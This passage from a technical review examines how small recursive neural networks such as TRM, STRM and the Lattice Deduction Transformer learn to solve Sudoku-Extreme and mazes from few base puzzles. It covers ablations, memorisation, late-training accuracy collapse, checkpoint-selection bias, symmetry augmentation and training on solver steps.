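The comparison may put the other networks at a disadvantage. Glass and colleagues tuned TRM's training settings thoroughly but trained the other three with the original authors' settings. RSM's settings came from a training set nearly 4,000 times larger and may not suit 1,000 puzzles. Using test puzzles to choose the best checkpoint also raises the scores in that column slightly, although this affects all the networks.

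TRM's best and final scores differ, which is another reason not to rely on a single score. Late in training, its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising while its accuracy on new ones fell. The two runs ended at 84.6% and 70.0%. This is the reverse of grokking, and it means that stopping early on Sudoku can be better than training longer.

### Five thousand puzzles instead of one thousand

Comparisons between published scores usually change several things at once. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the number of distinct puzzles. They trained FPRM and their own SFPRM on two sets of a million examples, one with 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 base puzzles and the other with 200 copies of each of 5,000. Training ran for 78,125 updates on each set.

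| Network | 1,000 puzzles × 1,000 copies | 5,000 puzzles × 200 copies |
|---|---|---|
| SFPRM, best checkpoint | 87.0% | 92.8% |
| SFPRM, final checkpoint | 12.2% | 92.8% |
| FPRM | 78.5% | 78.4% |

SFPRM learned to solve most new puzzles when trained on 1,000 base puzzles, but lost nearly all of this ability as training continued. With 5,000 base puzzles, its score was highest at the end of training. FPRM, a closely related network, did equally well with either set. The number of puzzles a network needs therefore depends on its design and training.

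The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each result comes from one run, and the SFPRM run on 1,000 puzzles used one form of dropout while the main runs used two. The weaker regularisation may have contributed to the collapse. But Glass and colleagues also saw SFPRM collapse in both of their runs on 1,000 puzzles, so the collapse isn't limited to a single run.

SFPRM also used 5,000 base puzzles to reach its published 96.6%. The increase from 92.8% came from 25% more updates and some changed settings, without any new puzzles.

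The two groups' results for the same network still don't agree well. SFPRM's best score on 1,000 puzzles was 87.0% for Zela and colleagues but 73.6% for Glass and colleagues, who trained it for about a sixth fewer updates. With FPRM, the two groups got 78.5% and 71.1%, both far below its published 94.2%.

Part of FPRM's gap may come from the amount of computation used at test time. The published result used up to 35,000 applications of the network per puzzle, about 100 times TRM's 336. The published run also trained for 60,000 epochs, compared with 50,000 in Glass and colleagues' experiment. But longer training alone doesn't explain the difference, because Zela and colleagues trained FPRM for as many updates as the published run and their result was still almost 16 points lower.

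### Networks that now do better than TRM

Glass and colleagues' simplified successor to TRM solved 92.1% of new puzzles at its best checkpoint and 91.2% at the end of training. It used the same 1,000 base puzzles, number of parameters and computation per segment as TRM. This is good evidence of better generalisation from the same data, although it comes from only two runs.

Other networks score higher by making several attempts at each puzzle. Baek and colleagues added learned random variation to the recursion, so the same network can reach different answers to the same puzzle. A single attempt solved 86.6% of puzzles, compared with 83.6% for TRM in their runs. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because each network had only three runs, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.3 points. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised the score to 96.1%.

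Twenty attempts also take about 20 times as much computation. When Baek and colleagues gave TRM almost the same amount, by letting it run for 320 segments instead of 16, it reached 92.1%. About two thirds of the random version's 12.5-point advantage over ordinary TRM disappears when the two use similar amounts of computation. The random version is still much faster because its attempts can run in parallel, taking 184 milliseconds per puzzle compared with 2,755 for the longer TRM run.

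Glass and colleagues list even higher scores. A probabilistic version of TRM, which runs many noisy attempts and uses the halting output to choose among them, reached 98.75%. A network trained to remove noise from corrupted answers reached 99.90%. Another method reached 96.9% by training four latent states in parallel, using the same compute as a single model.

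## Which design and training choices reduce memorisation?

TRM solves 87.4% of new Sudokus after training on 1,000, although it very probably has the capacity to memorise all 1,000 solutions. Researchers test which of its features matter with ablations, in which they change one part of the network, retrain it and compare the scores. The changed network may score lower on new puzzles because it memorised more or because it learned less overall, and its accuracy on the training puzzles helps to distinguish these causes.

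### Changing one part of TRM

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested these changes on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Change to TRM | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| A separate network for each state | 82.4% |
| No weight averaging | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| Attention instead of a fixed mixing layer | 74.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
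| Gradient through the last update of each state only | 56.5% |

The table gives one score per version and no training accuracies. Baek and colleagues trained the unchanged network three times and got a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so even the smallest difference in the table is probably not due to chance. The reasons for the differences are less certain.

Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the four-layer version's lower score to overfitting, because doubling the layers doubles the parameters to 10 million. But the four-layer version also updates its scratchpad three times per cycle instead of six, to keep computation similar, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having more weights from that of reusing them less. Song and Ye found that larger networks memorise sooner in modular arithmetic. The same may be true on Sudoku, but nobody seems to have measured it.

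The fixed mixing layer uses the same weights for every puzzle, which suits Sudoku because the same cells always constrain each other. A network with attention has to use the cells' contents to work out which ones to combine, which gives it more opportunity to learn patterns specific to the training puzzles. But the advantage of fixed mixing depends on the task, and on 30×30 mazes the fixed mixing version solved none, while the attention version solved 85.3%.

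With one state, the same vectors have to hold both the current answer and the intermediate work. The seven-state version keeps a separate scratchpad for each of the six updates in a cycle, and Jolicoeur-Martineau sees no reason a network would need that.

Unlike the other features, weight averaging doesn't affect training. After each update, the training program also updates a running average of the weights, which keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the current weights. Testing the model with this average instead of the current weights adds 7.5 points. On small datasets, the weights can change abruptly from one stage of training to the next, and averaging over roughly the last thousand updates smooths this out.

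Some other attempts failed badly enough that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports them without scores. Mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several alternative feed-forward blocks and use only some of them for each cell, greatly reduced generalisation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the reason is again too much capacity. But having fewer parameters does not always help, since using the same weights to read digits in and to produce them also caused a large drop in generalisation.

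Removing early halting also lowered generalisation significantly. In a full run, the network would start on 3.75 million puzzles, counting repeats, if each took all 16 segments, compared with 30 million if each took two. Early halting therefore gives the network more varied examples for the same amount of computation.

### How far back the gradient reaches

Computing the gradient through only the last update of each state, as HRM does, lowered TRM's score to 56.5%. This is close to HRM's 55.0%, so the longer gradient probably accounts for much of TRM's advantage. Without the longer gradient, training can't directly adjust how earlier scratchpad updates contribute to the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried computing the gradient through the last four of the seven calls in a cycle, but this did not improve generalisation.

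Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, measured the same effect in a small network that passes messages between Sudoku cells in the same row, column or box. Each segment had 27 rounds of messages. The network solved 15.8% of validation puzzles when trained with a gradient through the last 3 rounds, 25.0% with the last 9, 41.4% with the last 18 and 87.2% with all 27. With 3 or 9 rounds, it never got past an early plateau, which looks more like a failure to learn than memorisation.

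A longer gradient can also be too long. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained networks to fill in the missing operators in arithmetic expressions with known results. Training used results from 0 to 101, and the out-of-distribution test used results from 102 to 201. Each segment had four cycles with two scratchpad updates each:

| Gradient covers | Results 0 to 101 | Results 102 to 201 |
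|---|---|---|
| Last two cycles, one scratchpad update in each | 99.5% | 7.9% |
| Last two cycles, both scratchpad updates | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| All four cycles, both scratchpad updates | 89.1% | 59.9% |

The version that scored highest on familiar results did worst on larger ones, so a good score on the easier test does not guarantee that the learned procedure also works on larger results. Each setting had only one run, and the pattern across the eight settings was irregular. For instance, the setting that passed a gradient through one update in each of the four cycles scored 65.5% on the larger results.

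Some training methods avoid computing gradients through the full sequence of steps. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) uses energy-based models, which assign every possible grid a number, called its energy, and search for a grid with low energy. Training such a model to predict each cell from the others took about 70 milliseconds and gave 100% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 48.8% when it was trained through the full sequence of steps.

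### A single state with fast and slow channels

In the TRM ablations, a network with one state did much worse than a network with two. Glass and colleagues still built their simplified model, STRM, around a single state. In their runs, a plain single-state network overfitted, fitting almost all its training examples but solving only 55.0% of new puzzles.

STRM prevents this by averaging the network's outputs over time. Each cell's state has 512 numbers, or channels. After every call to the network, channel *d* moves part of the way from its old value *s<sub>d</sub>* to the new output *o<sub>d</sub>*:

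$$s_d \leftarrow (1-a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,o_d$$

The rate *a<sub>d</sub>* is fixed for each channel and ranges from 1 to 1/49. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output. A channel with a rate of 1/49 takes about 2% of its new value from the latest output, and still holds about 65% of its starting value after the 21 calls in a segment. This averaging happens within the computation for a single puzzle and affects training, unlike weight averaging.

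The network reads all channels at every call, but the answer and the decision to halt come only from the slower half, whose rates are about 1/7 or less. The fast channels can serve as working memory, and their contents affect the answer only if later calls write them into the slow channels. During training, STRM also randomly speeds up or slows down the channels for each puzzle, so the network can't rely on exact rates.

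Each result in the table is an average of two runs, measured at the end of training:

| Version of STRM | Training accuracy | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| No random changes to the rates | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Answer read from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| Same rate (1/7) for all channels | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

### Is the slow readout what prevents overfitting?

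Glass and colleagues argue that reading the answer from a slow, delayed state acts as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting. They think TRM's separate answer state works the same way, because it changes only once every seven calls.

The ablations support the idea that averaging reduces overfitting. Without averaging, accuracy rises from 95.6% to 99.3% on the training puzzles and falls by 36 points on new ones. The fall on new puzzles is much stronger evidence than the rise on training puzzles, because the training accuracies come from batches that mix puzzles at different stages of the recursion. A slow readout may not yet have reached the right answer in the early stages, so part of the difference in training accuracy may reflect slower answers rather than less memorisation.

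Reading only the slow channels contributes less than averaging does. Averaging with a single rate for all channels recovers 27 of the 36 points, using different rates adds another 5, and reading only the slow channels adds the last 4. Those last 4 points are uncertain, because the two runs without that restriction scored 83.4% and 90.5%, compared with 90.3% and 92.1% for the full version. Averaging also limits how far the state can move in one call, and no experiment averages only the answer while leaving the working memory fast. The benefit could therefore come from steadier updates as well as from the delay.

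Other single-state networks generalise without slow channels. In *Random Recursive Models*, Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026) keep two layers and choose one at random for each step. Their network solved 87.2% of new Sudokus, almost the same as the 87.6% they measured for TRM. Besides the random order, it differed from TRM's failed single-state version by using twice as many segments, each half as long. A version with one layer, and so no random order, also did well. Without deep supervision, however, the network memorised its training data and generalised poorly.

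*Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes another single-state network, in which each update moves the state towards lower energy. The network scored 98.96% on Sudoku-Extreme, but 60.05% when its updates no longer used the energy. A slow readout is therefore not the only way to stop a single state from overfitting.

### Accuracy that falls late in training

In Glass and colleagues' runs, TRM's accuracy on new Sudokus fell from 88.3% at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 77.3% at the end of training, while its training accuracy kept rising. The size of the drop varied a lot between runs. Two more runs at a slightly higher learning rate ended at 82.6% and 69.8%, and the random seed that had done better at the lower rate did worse at this one. On Maze-Hard, one run's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 72.1%, while the other's ended about a percentage point below its best.

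All these runs used weight averaging. An average over about a thousand updates can smooth out sudden changes, but it can't undo a gradual shift over tens of thousands. STRM lost only about one point in each of its four runs on Sudoku and mazes. The random changes to its rates seem to help. Without them, it lost 2.3 points late in training on Sudoku instead of 0.9.

TRM's decline is the reverse of grokking, in which longer training helps. This may be because the remaining training loss comes mostly from puzzles that the general procedure doesn't yet solve. Storing details of those puzzles would lower the loss but change weights that the procedure also uses. No experiment has tested this directly, though it fits Zela and colleagues' finding that SFPRM collapsed with 1,000 base puzzles but not with 5,000.

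Networks that have grokked can also decline if training continues for long enough. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a substantial drop in test accuracy in both networks it examines, and weight decay reduced the drop in one of them. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), test accuracy collapsed without weight decay but only dipped and then levelled off with it. Weight decay doesn't always prevent a decline, though, since all the TRM runs described here used it.

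### Choosing a checkpoint with test puzzles

When accuracy declines late in training, a network's score depends on when researchers measure it. For each Sudoku run, Glass and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints on 10,368 test puzzles and chose the best. This biases the score upward, because each measured score is partly luck and the highest one is more likely to have been lucky.

An accuracy near 88% measured on 10,368 puzzles has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate that checkpoint's true accuracy by about 0.6 points. Glass and colleagues then tested the chosen checkpoint on all 422,786 test puzzles. The 10,368 puzzles used to choose it make up only 2.5% of that set, so almost none of the bias remains in the reported Sudoku scores.

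The bias can be larger on Maze-Hard, where the checkpoint was chosen on the same 1,000 mazes used for the reported score. The standard error there is about 0.75 points, and under the same assumptions the bias would be up to 1.4 points. The best checkpoints of TRM and STRM differed by 0.3 points, so that comparison doesn't show which model is better.

A bigger problem is that choosing a checkpoint requires extra puzzles with known solutions, in this case ten times as many as the network trained on. Someone with only 1,000 solved Sudokus would have to set some aside for this. Salvatori and colleagues chose checkpoints using validation puzzles separate from the test set, which removes the bias from the test score but still requires solved puzzles beyond the 1,000 in the training set.

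The final score avoids both problems but can make a network look much worse than it was earlier in training, as it does for SFPRM. Reporting both scores, as Glass and colleagues do, shows how well a network can generalise and whether it keeps doing so.

### Unstable states

A recursive network applies the same layers hundreds of times, so small errors in its state can build up. Shakhvalieva and colleagues limit how much the state can change by capping each scratchpad update at 70% of the state's current length. A learned gate then sets the fraction of the update applied to each cell. The gate resembles STRM's rates, except that the network computes a value for each cell instead of using a fixed value for each channel.

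Adding the gate raised accuracy on Sudoku from 97.3% to 98.4% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 1.1 points to 0.25. The full set of stabilising measures, including dropout and random noise, had a clearer benefit on the Game of Life, where a network must predict how a pattern of cells develops under a fixed rule. These measures raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 3.3 points to 0.1.

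According to Glass and colleagues, Shakhvalieva and colleagues identified unstable states as the main bottleneck for recursive networks. That may be true when puzzles are plentiful, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained on the full set of 3.8 million Sudokus, where overfitting is much less of a problem. With 1,000 base puzzles, the single-state network without averaging reached 99.3% on its training examples but generalised poorly, so instability didn't prevent it from fitting the training data.

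Their comparison with older networks on Sudoku is also hard to interpret. They report 50.0% accuracy for HRM, although Wang and colleagues reported nearly perfect accuracy when HRM trained on all the puzzles. The comparisons between versions of their own network are more reliable.

### How small the network can be

Salvatori and colleagues trained much smaller networks on 1,000 Sudokus and tested them on 1,000 new ones:

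| Parameters | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 53.9% |
| 9,000 | 87.4% |
| 12,000 | 98.5% |
| 16,000 | 98.6% |
| 24,000 | 99.1% |
| 32,000 | 98.1% |

The network with 12,000 parameters is probably too small to have memorised its training puzzles. By the estimate used for Sapunov's network, storing the blank cells of 1,000 puzzles takes about 180,000 bits, but 12,000 parameters can hold only about 43,000. The drop in accuracy below that size is therefore more likely due to having too few parameters for the solving procedure than to memorisation.

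But these networks get a lot of help from their design and from search at test time. The design specifies which cells constrain each other, which TRM has to learn from examples, and treats equivalent rows, columns and boxes alike. The search procedure repeatedly removes unlikely digits, guesses a cell if the puzzle is still unsolved, and starts again if it reaches a contradiction. It runs up to 64 attempts in parallel.

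The smallest workable size depends on the design. When Salvatori and colleagues routed messages through separate units for rows, columns and boxes, accuracy at 12,000 parameters was only 82.9%. A transformer with the same kind of search but no built-in map of the constraints solved 96.9% of puzzles with 32,000 parameters and at most 20% with 16,000. Built-in structure isn't enough by itself, since an older message-passing network with 32,000 parameters and a conventional training method solved only 13.2%.

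*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) introduced this search method. Its larger transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, failed on about one in 1,700 test puzzles after 2,000 updates on the same number of base puzzles. But adding parameters beyond the minimum doesn't necessarily help. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found no consistent gain from more than four layers or a larger state, even with far more training data.

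### Recursion compared with added depth

If TRM's 672 layers each had different weights, the network would have about 1.7 billion parameters. Recursion restricts a network to procedures that repeat the same steps, which may suit Sudoku because the same constraints apply at every stage of solving. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that networks with repeated layers lose some capacity for memorisation but reason better.

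No settled theory explains why recursion generalises better than added depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion reduces overfitting but has no theory to support this. Reusing weights can't be the whole explanation, because Sapunov's network also reused them and still generalised poorly from 1,000 puzzles. More recursion doesn't always help. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, TRM's accuracy rose from 63.2% with 7 layers applied per segment to 81.9% with 20 and 87.4% with 42, but fell to 84.2% with 72.

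## Can transformed copies or worked steps make up for having few puzzles?

The 1,000 transformed copies of each base puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme are essentially the same puzzle, but they can help a network learn which features of a grid don't matter. Worked steps show how to get from the puzzle to its solution. Either could let a network learn more from the same puzzles.

### The symmetries of Sudoku

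Some changes to a Sudoku leave its rules intact, so applying the same change to the solution gives the new puzzle's solution. The nine rows form three bands of three, and the nine columns form three stacks of three.

| Change | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Relabel the nine digits | 9! = 362,880 |
| Reorder the rows within each band | 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 |
| Reorder the bands | 6 |
| Reorder the columns within each stack | 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 |
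| Reorder the stacks | 6 |
| Exchange rows and columns (transpose), or not | 2 |

These choices are independent, so their numbers multiply:

$$9! \times 6^8 \times 2 = 1{,}218{,}998{,}108{,}160 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12}$$

Other changes break the rules. Swapping rows 3 and 4, for example, moves digits into different 3×3 boxes, which may then contain the same digit twice.

One Sudoku puzzle can be transformed into about 1.2 trillion versions, so a thousand copies cover less than a billionth of them. Even all 1.2 trillion would leave most of Sudoku uncovered, because dividing the 6.67 × 10<sup>21</sup> completed grids by the number of symmetries gives about 5.5 billion essentially different grids.

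Smaller grids are poor tests of generalisation because there are far fewer essentially different ones. Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, checked every symmetry for test solutions that were transformed copies of training solutions. None of the 9×9 test solutions were, but all 180 of the 6×6 ones were, because only about fifty essentially different 6×6 grids exist.

### Why a copy looks new to a network

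Here are a 4×4 Sudoku and a copy of it in which 1 has become 3, 2 has become 4, 3 has become 2 and 4 has become 1:

```
 Original         Copy

 1 · | 3 4       3 · | 2 1
 · · | · ·       · · | · ·
 ----+----       ----+----
 2 · | · ·       4 · | · ·
 · 3 | · 1       · 2 | · 3
```

A person can solve the original and the copy in the same way. In the top row, for instance, the blank takes the missing digit, which is 2 in the original and 4 in the copy. But a network such as TRM learns a separate vector for each digit, and at the start of training nothing marks the digits as interchangeable. None of the six given cells contains the same digit in both grids. If the network has memorised that 1, 3 and 4 in the top row go with a 2 in the blank, this doesn't help it fill the blank in the copy, where the row has 3, 2 and 1.

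There are 24 ways to label that row. A network can store 24 separate associations or learn that the blank takes the missing digit. Copies therefore increase how much a network must store to memorise the answers, without making the rule harder to represent. Extra equations have a similar effect in modular addition.

### Room for a million copies

By a rough estimate, again based on capacities measured in ordinary transformers, TRM could not store a million copies separately. At 72.5 bits per solution, the copies would take up to 72.5 million bits, or about 14 bits for each of TRM's 5 million parameters. The most that Morris and colleagues measured in any of their networks was 3.9 bits per parameter. HRM would need only 2.7 bits per parameter, so the estimate doesn't rule out that it could store the copies separately.

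A list of where each copy came from would not fit in TRM either. Identifying one of 1,000 base puzzles takes 10 bits and identifying one of 1.2 trillion transformations takes 40, so the list would need 50 bits per copy, or 50 million bits for all million copies. A network of TRM's size that fits all of them must therefore use the given digits to work out something that many copies have in common.

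A network trained on transformed copies could still fail to learn the rules of Sudoku. In principle, it could identify the base puzzle behind each copy, retrieve the stored solution and apply the same transformation to it. It would then need to store only 1,000 solutions, and it would solve no new puzzles. It could also learn deductions that happen to work in the base puzzles but not in general.

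Something like this seems to happen in practice. Glass and colleagues measured training accuracy on the training batches, which included transformed copies as well as base puzzles. Their single-state network without averaging got 99.3% of these right but only 55.0% of new puzzles. It had about 5 million parameters, so it probably couldn't have stored the copies separately. It had found something the copies shared, but this was not enough to solve the other 45% of new puzzles. Sapunov's network may be a more extreme case.

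Transformed copies also help less than new puzzles, at least for Zela and colleagues' network, which collapsed late in training with 1,000 base puzzles but not with 5,000.

### From below 1% to 96.5%

Relabelling the digits can nevertheless have a very large effect. Komissarov trained networks on generated 9×9 puzzles with 25 given digits. These are easier than Sudoku-Extreme, since an ordinary solver program needed a median of only three guesses. Without relabelled copies, three networks solved 0, 0 and 1 of the 180 test puzzles. With them, networks solved an average of 96.5%.

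Komissarov's networks filled in most of the grid in their first pass. Without relabelling, about 59% of those digits were right, compared with more than 99.8% with it. The networks apparently had not learned from the original puzzles alone that all digits follow the same rules.

They did not have to learn the layout of the grid, because Komissarov had built into their attention step which cells share a row, column or box. This matters for how well relabelling works. On 6×6 puzzles, Komissarov compared this design with one that has to learn the role of each position:

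| Design | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | 49.4% | 0.0% |
| Built-in rows, columns and boxes | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Relabelling makes the training examples more varied and so harder to fit, and 5,000 updates were evidently too few for the first design. Komissarov thinks the first design would catch up with longer training but has not tested this with relabelled copies. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences in the first row and between the rows are too large to be due to chance.

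### Building the symmetry into the network

A network can also treat digits alike by design, which makes relabelled copies unnecessary. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* describes a recursive network with a separate vector for every combination of cell and digit, so a 4×4 puzzle has 64 vectors instead of 16. The network uses the same starting vector and the same weights for all digits. One attention step combines information across cells, and another combines it across digits.

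If *f* is the network and π any relabelling of the digits, this design guarantees that

$$f(\pi(x)) = \pi(f(x))$$

for every puzzle *x*, even before training. Relabelling the puzzle relabels the answer and changes nothing else. In an ordinary network, this equation holds only as far as training has made it hold.

Applying the same approach to the cells would treat too many rearrangements as equivalent. A recursive network with attention and no information about position treats all rearrangements of the 81 cells alike, but only 3,359,232 of them preserve Sudoku's rules. Such a network could not distinguish cells that share a row from cells that do not. It therefore needs information about position, and it still has to learn symmetries such as the interchangeability of bands from examples or transformed copies.

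The symmetric network did better than HRM and TRM on 9×9 Sudoku, and it needed much less augmentation on ARC. Symmetry may not be the only reason, since the network also uses nine times as many vectors on a Sudoku.

### Ten base puzzles

Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, trained networks on only ten base puzzles. In each of 6,000 passes, they transformed every puzzle afresh, using all the symmetries in the table above. The networks thus trained on 60,000 grids and hardly ever on the same one twice, so remembering a particular copy would have been useless.

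They compared an ordinary transformer with a design called STRAT, which divides each cell's vector into two parts. One part describes the cell's row, column and box, and any digit given in the puzzle. The other holds the provisional answer. STRAT uses only the first part to choose which cells to combine, so a wrong provisional answer can't affect that choice.

STRAT solved 86.6% of 1,090 new puzzles and the transformer solved 27.9%, averaged over ten runs. Both had 16 attention layers and used the same copies, but the transformer had about twice as many parameters (805,000 compared with 396,000). Ten puzzles and their copies can therefore be enough for a model to learn a procedure that solves most new puzzles, but only if the model has a suitable design.

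STRAT's score isn't comparable to TRM's 87.4%, although the two are close. STRAT's puzzles have 36 given digits on average, which makes them far easier than Sudoku-Extreme, and both STRAT and the transformer received each cell's row, column and box as part of the input. On 500 puzzles with unevenly distributed givens, STRAT still solved 83.8% and the transformer only 10.2%, but all 500 are copies of eight puzzles, so this is weaker evidence than results on 500 distinct puzzles would be.

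### Copies with inconsistent answers

Whoever makes the transformed copies has to know which transformations are valid, so augmentation adds human knowledge of the rules to the training set. A subtle mistake in augmenting mazes ruined the training.

A square maze can be rotated and mirrored in eight ways. TRM's code applied the same change to the maze and to its recorded solution. The transformed solution is still a shortest path, but it often differs from the one the answer key would contain for that maze, because the search program that produced the key always breaks ties between equally short paths in the same way.

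Suppose the goal is one cell to the right of the start and one cell below it, and both routes are open. The program tries going right first, so it records the path as right, then down. Mirroring the maze along the diagonal leaves it unchanged but turns the path into down, then right. The training set now has two answers for the same maze, and the test counts only the first as correct.

Glass and colleagues report that training on such copies reduced TRM's accuracy on Maze-Hard from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recomputed the path for every transformed maze with the original tie-breaking rule, accuracy reached 94.5%. That figure is the average for the best checkpoints of two runs, and they also changed TRM's training settings, so correct copies may not account for the whole improvement over 84.6%.

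Strict marking doesn't fully explain the low score. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports a similar test that accepted any shortest path, and augmentation still lowered TRM's best accuracy from 91.9% to 21.3%, so the network often failed to produce any shortest path. A possible reason is that the network predicts all cells at once, and if the training labels are split between two routes, it may combine parts of both.

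HRM did better with augmentation. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.2% to 84.6%, though it needed about three times as many updates to get there. When only the recorded paths counted as correct, the same trained network scored 16.7%, because it had learned to find shortest paths but usually not the ones in the answer key. It is unclear why the two networks reacted so differently.

### Training on the order of the steps

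Transformed copies vary the puzzles, but the network must still learn how to solve them. Another approach is to include the solving process in the training data, at minimum the order in which a solver fills in the cells.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, tested this on a transformer with 42 million parameters. It writes out a solution one cell at a time, giving the row, the column and the digit. They trained it on the same solutions in three different orders:

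| Order of the cells in training | Blank cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Row by row from the top left | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| As a solver program filled them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The solver used seven strategies that people commonly apply. The training data included only the order in which it found the digits, not its reasoning or the candidates it had ruled out. This order alone raised the share of solved puzzles from 7.2% to 87.2%.

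When a network works row by row, it has to fill in the first blank cell before any other, even if that digit depends on a long chain of deductions, and it has only eight layers to complete the chain. In the solver's order, each digit follows fairly directly from those already in the grid, and the network can use its earlier answers.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lies in choosing the next cell or in finding its digit. They let the solver choose each cell and had the network supply only the digit. The network trained in the solver's order then got 99.0% of cells right, so most of its mistakes had come from attempting cells too early. The same help raised accuracy to only 54.6% for the network trained in random order, which had not learned to find the digits even in easy cells.

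Keeping the five most probable partial solutions at each step, instead of one, raised the share of puzzles solved from 87.2% to 94.2%.

But these networks had 1.8 million training puzzles, all of which the solver could finish without guessing. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a model trained on more detailed steps, using 20 million written-out solutions. Each puzzle produced at most five of these, so the dataset covers at least 4 million puzzles. The solutions follow five strategies, one of which tries digits in turn and backtracks from mistakes. The model solved close to 100% of puzzles with 30 to 36 given digits.

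Both experiments show that worked steps help a network learn a procedure, and Shah and colleagues' comparison shows that the benefit can be very large. But neither experiment used a small training set, so they don't show that worked steps can make up for having few puzzles.

### Learning to eliminate candidates

The Lattice Deduction Transformer learns from intermediate steps with only 1,000 base puzzles. It generates these steps itself during training, so it doesn't need a solver program to provide them.

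The network works on lists of candidates, as many people do when they solve Sudokus with a pencil. For each cell it keeps the set of digits that are still possible, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 yes-or-no entries. A given cell starts with one candidate and a blank cell with all nine. Its search, which Salvatori and colleagues also used, runs in rounds of up to three steps:

1. The network assigns a confidence to every remaining candidate and removes those below 0.1.
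2. A separate output estimates whether the grid has become contradictory. If it has, or if a cell has no candidates left, the attempt starts again from the original puzzle.
3. If the grid is neither solved nor contradictory, the program picks a random undecided cell and fills in the most likely digit as a guess.

In training, the network goes through the same process, so it learns from the half-solved grids that its own eliminations and guesses produce. If *x<sub>c</sub>* is the current set of candidates in cell *c*, and *y<sub>c</sub>* is the digit in the solution, the training target for that cell is

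$$\text{target}_c = x_c \cap \{y_c\}$$

as long as the solution is still possible. If an earlier step has removed a correct digit, the network should report a contradiction instead. The training data therefore contains no worked deductions, only solutions. But a single solution provides targets for a great many different half-solved grids. Most training attempts also start from a puzzle with some blanks already filled in, sometimes wrongly.

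Removing a correct candidate is a much worse error than keeping a wrong one, because a removed candidate never comes back in that attempt. The loss therefore gives it eight times the weight. If a candidate is correct with probability *p*, the confidence *q* that minimises this weighted loss is

$$q = \frac{8p}{8p + (1-p)}$$

This falls below the threshold of 0.1 only if *p* is less than about 1.4%, so a well-calibrated network removes a candidate only when it is almost certain the digit is wrong.

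After 4,000 updates (13 minutes on one processor), the 800,000-parameter network solved 99.988% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles within 1,000 rounds and 99.999% within 10,000. Three such networks gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In all other failures, they ran out of rounds and gave no answer. Fifteen networks together solved all 422,786 test puzzles, accepting an answer once three networks agreed.

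Training used less than a hundredth of the computation estimated for TRM, although solving a test puzzle took nearly four times as much. Longer training made the results slightly worse, with the number of wrong answers rising from 4 to 282 after 8,000 updates.

### How much the copies contribute

The experiments on the Lattice Deduction Transformer directly compare transformed copies with new puzzles. The copies came from relabelling the digits and rotating or mirroring the grid, and these operations cover only about one in 420,000 of the possible transformations.

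| Training set | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 puzzles with copies | 99.988% |
| 1,000 puzzles without copies | 96.5% |
| 1,000 puzzles without copies, and no transformations in testing either | 31.6% |
| 3.8 million puzzles without copies | 99.994% |

For this network, training on transformed copies of 1,000 puzzles worked almost as well as training on about 3.8 million different puzzles. Without copies, it largely memorised its training set, as the 31.6% shows. The 96.5% is so much higher because at test time the program transforms the grid at random before each round, so a mistake tied to particular digits or positions doesn't recur every time. But without copies in training, the program still gave wrong answers to about 3.5% of the puzzles, and these were all of its failures.

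### How much search and structure contribute

The score depends heavily on search, since three quarters of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles were still unsolved after a single round. More training reduced the need for guessing, and the median number of consecutive calls to the network per puzzle fell from 1,142 after 1,000 updates to 162 after 4,000.

But search can't make up for weak deductions. The network normally applies its four layers 16 times per call. When it applied them only once per call, with the same weights, it solved 3.8% of puzzles within 1,000 rounds.

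Several parts of the training turned out to be essential. These scores come from networks trained for 2,000 updates:

| Version | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 99.9% |
| Layers applied once per call, in training and testing | 47.9% |
| No output for contradictions | 26.6% |
| Equal weight for both kinds of elimination error | 25.6% |
| No additional loss for predicting the digits | 24.0% |

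Without the contradiction output, every failure was a wrong answer. In the other three weakened versions, all or nearly all failures occurred because the search ran out of rounds. The partly filled starting grids mattered much less. Training only on complete attempts from the original puzzles lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, though wrong answers became more common.

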